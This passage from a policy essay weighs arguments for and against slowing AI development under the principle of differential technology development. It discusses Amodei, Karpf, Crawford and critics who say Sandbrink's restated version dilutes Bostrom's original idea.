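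Delay also causes deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Fist and Khan reply that limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because the same researchers and computers could apply existing AI to medicine and other fields. That is plausible for the computers, but researchers who specialize in training language models may not be much help in medicine.

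Some critics object less to slowing down than to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this concern, since it would let the government block dangerous training. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate a slowdown themselves, without waiting for such a law.

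Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of technological progress, gives a different reason to put protective technology first. Ord had suggested speeding up protection because preventing a risky technology may be too difficult. Crawford replies that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely even if they could prevent them. He considers slowing all progress a fundamental mistake, but was unsure whether he disagreed with differential technological development.

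Crawford's reason applies much better to AI than to mirror bacteria, which few people want. If the only problem were that nobody can stop AI, a government that became able to stop it would have less need for safety technologies. But if AI is also valuable, that government should still fund them, because they would let it allow more AI sooner. On this view, a targeted wait is easier to justify than a general pause, as long as somebody uses the wait to develop protection.

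### Is the restated principle a diluted version?

A reader who learned the idea from Bostrom could reasonably complain that Sandbrink and his co-authors weakened it. The original principle singles out technologies that threaten humanity's survival. Under the restated principle, a ministry could fund a fraud detector and a less sycophantic chatbot, do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI, and still truthfully say that it practised differential technology development. The more modest language in later versions strengthens the complaint.

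The best reply is that governments can use the restated principle. Many ministries are responsible for public health, computer security or research grants, but none is responsible for the order in which the world's technologies arrive. An official can get money for DNA screening by arguing that it reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic. The restated principle also largely addresses Brundage's complaint that Bostrom's book gave too little practical guidance.

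Many measures against ordinary harm also reduce existential risk. Legislators might require DNA screening because they fear a terrorist attack that kills a thousand people, and the same law would make it harder to carry out one that kills a billion. They could pass it without agreeing on the probability of extinction, which even specialists disagree about.

This reply is weaker where speeding up good technologies, the popular part of the advice, is not enough. Sandberg expects this part to win political support more easily than slowing or banning bad technologies, because researchers welcome new funding and fight threatened cuts. (He adds that it will meet opposition where people think one field's gain is another's loss.) Governments that treat the principle as a list of options will therefore tend to choose new defences and leave out delay. That may be fine for fraud, but delay could be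 the most important measure for a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

The criticism that the restated principle dilutes the original is therefore fair when a decision affects how fast AI as a whole advances, and mostly unfair otherwise. A government could keep the restated principle's practical advantages and add one check from the original by asking whether each project would bring powerful AI closer. A grant for DNA screening would easily pass this check, but a large contract for an AI company to build a better fraud detector might not if the company would spend the profits on training its next model.
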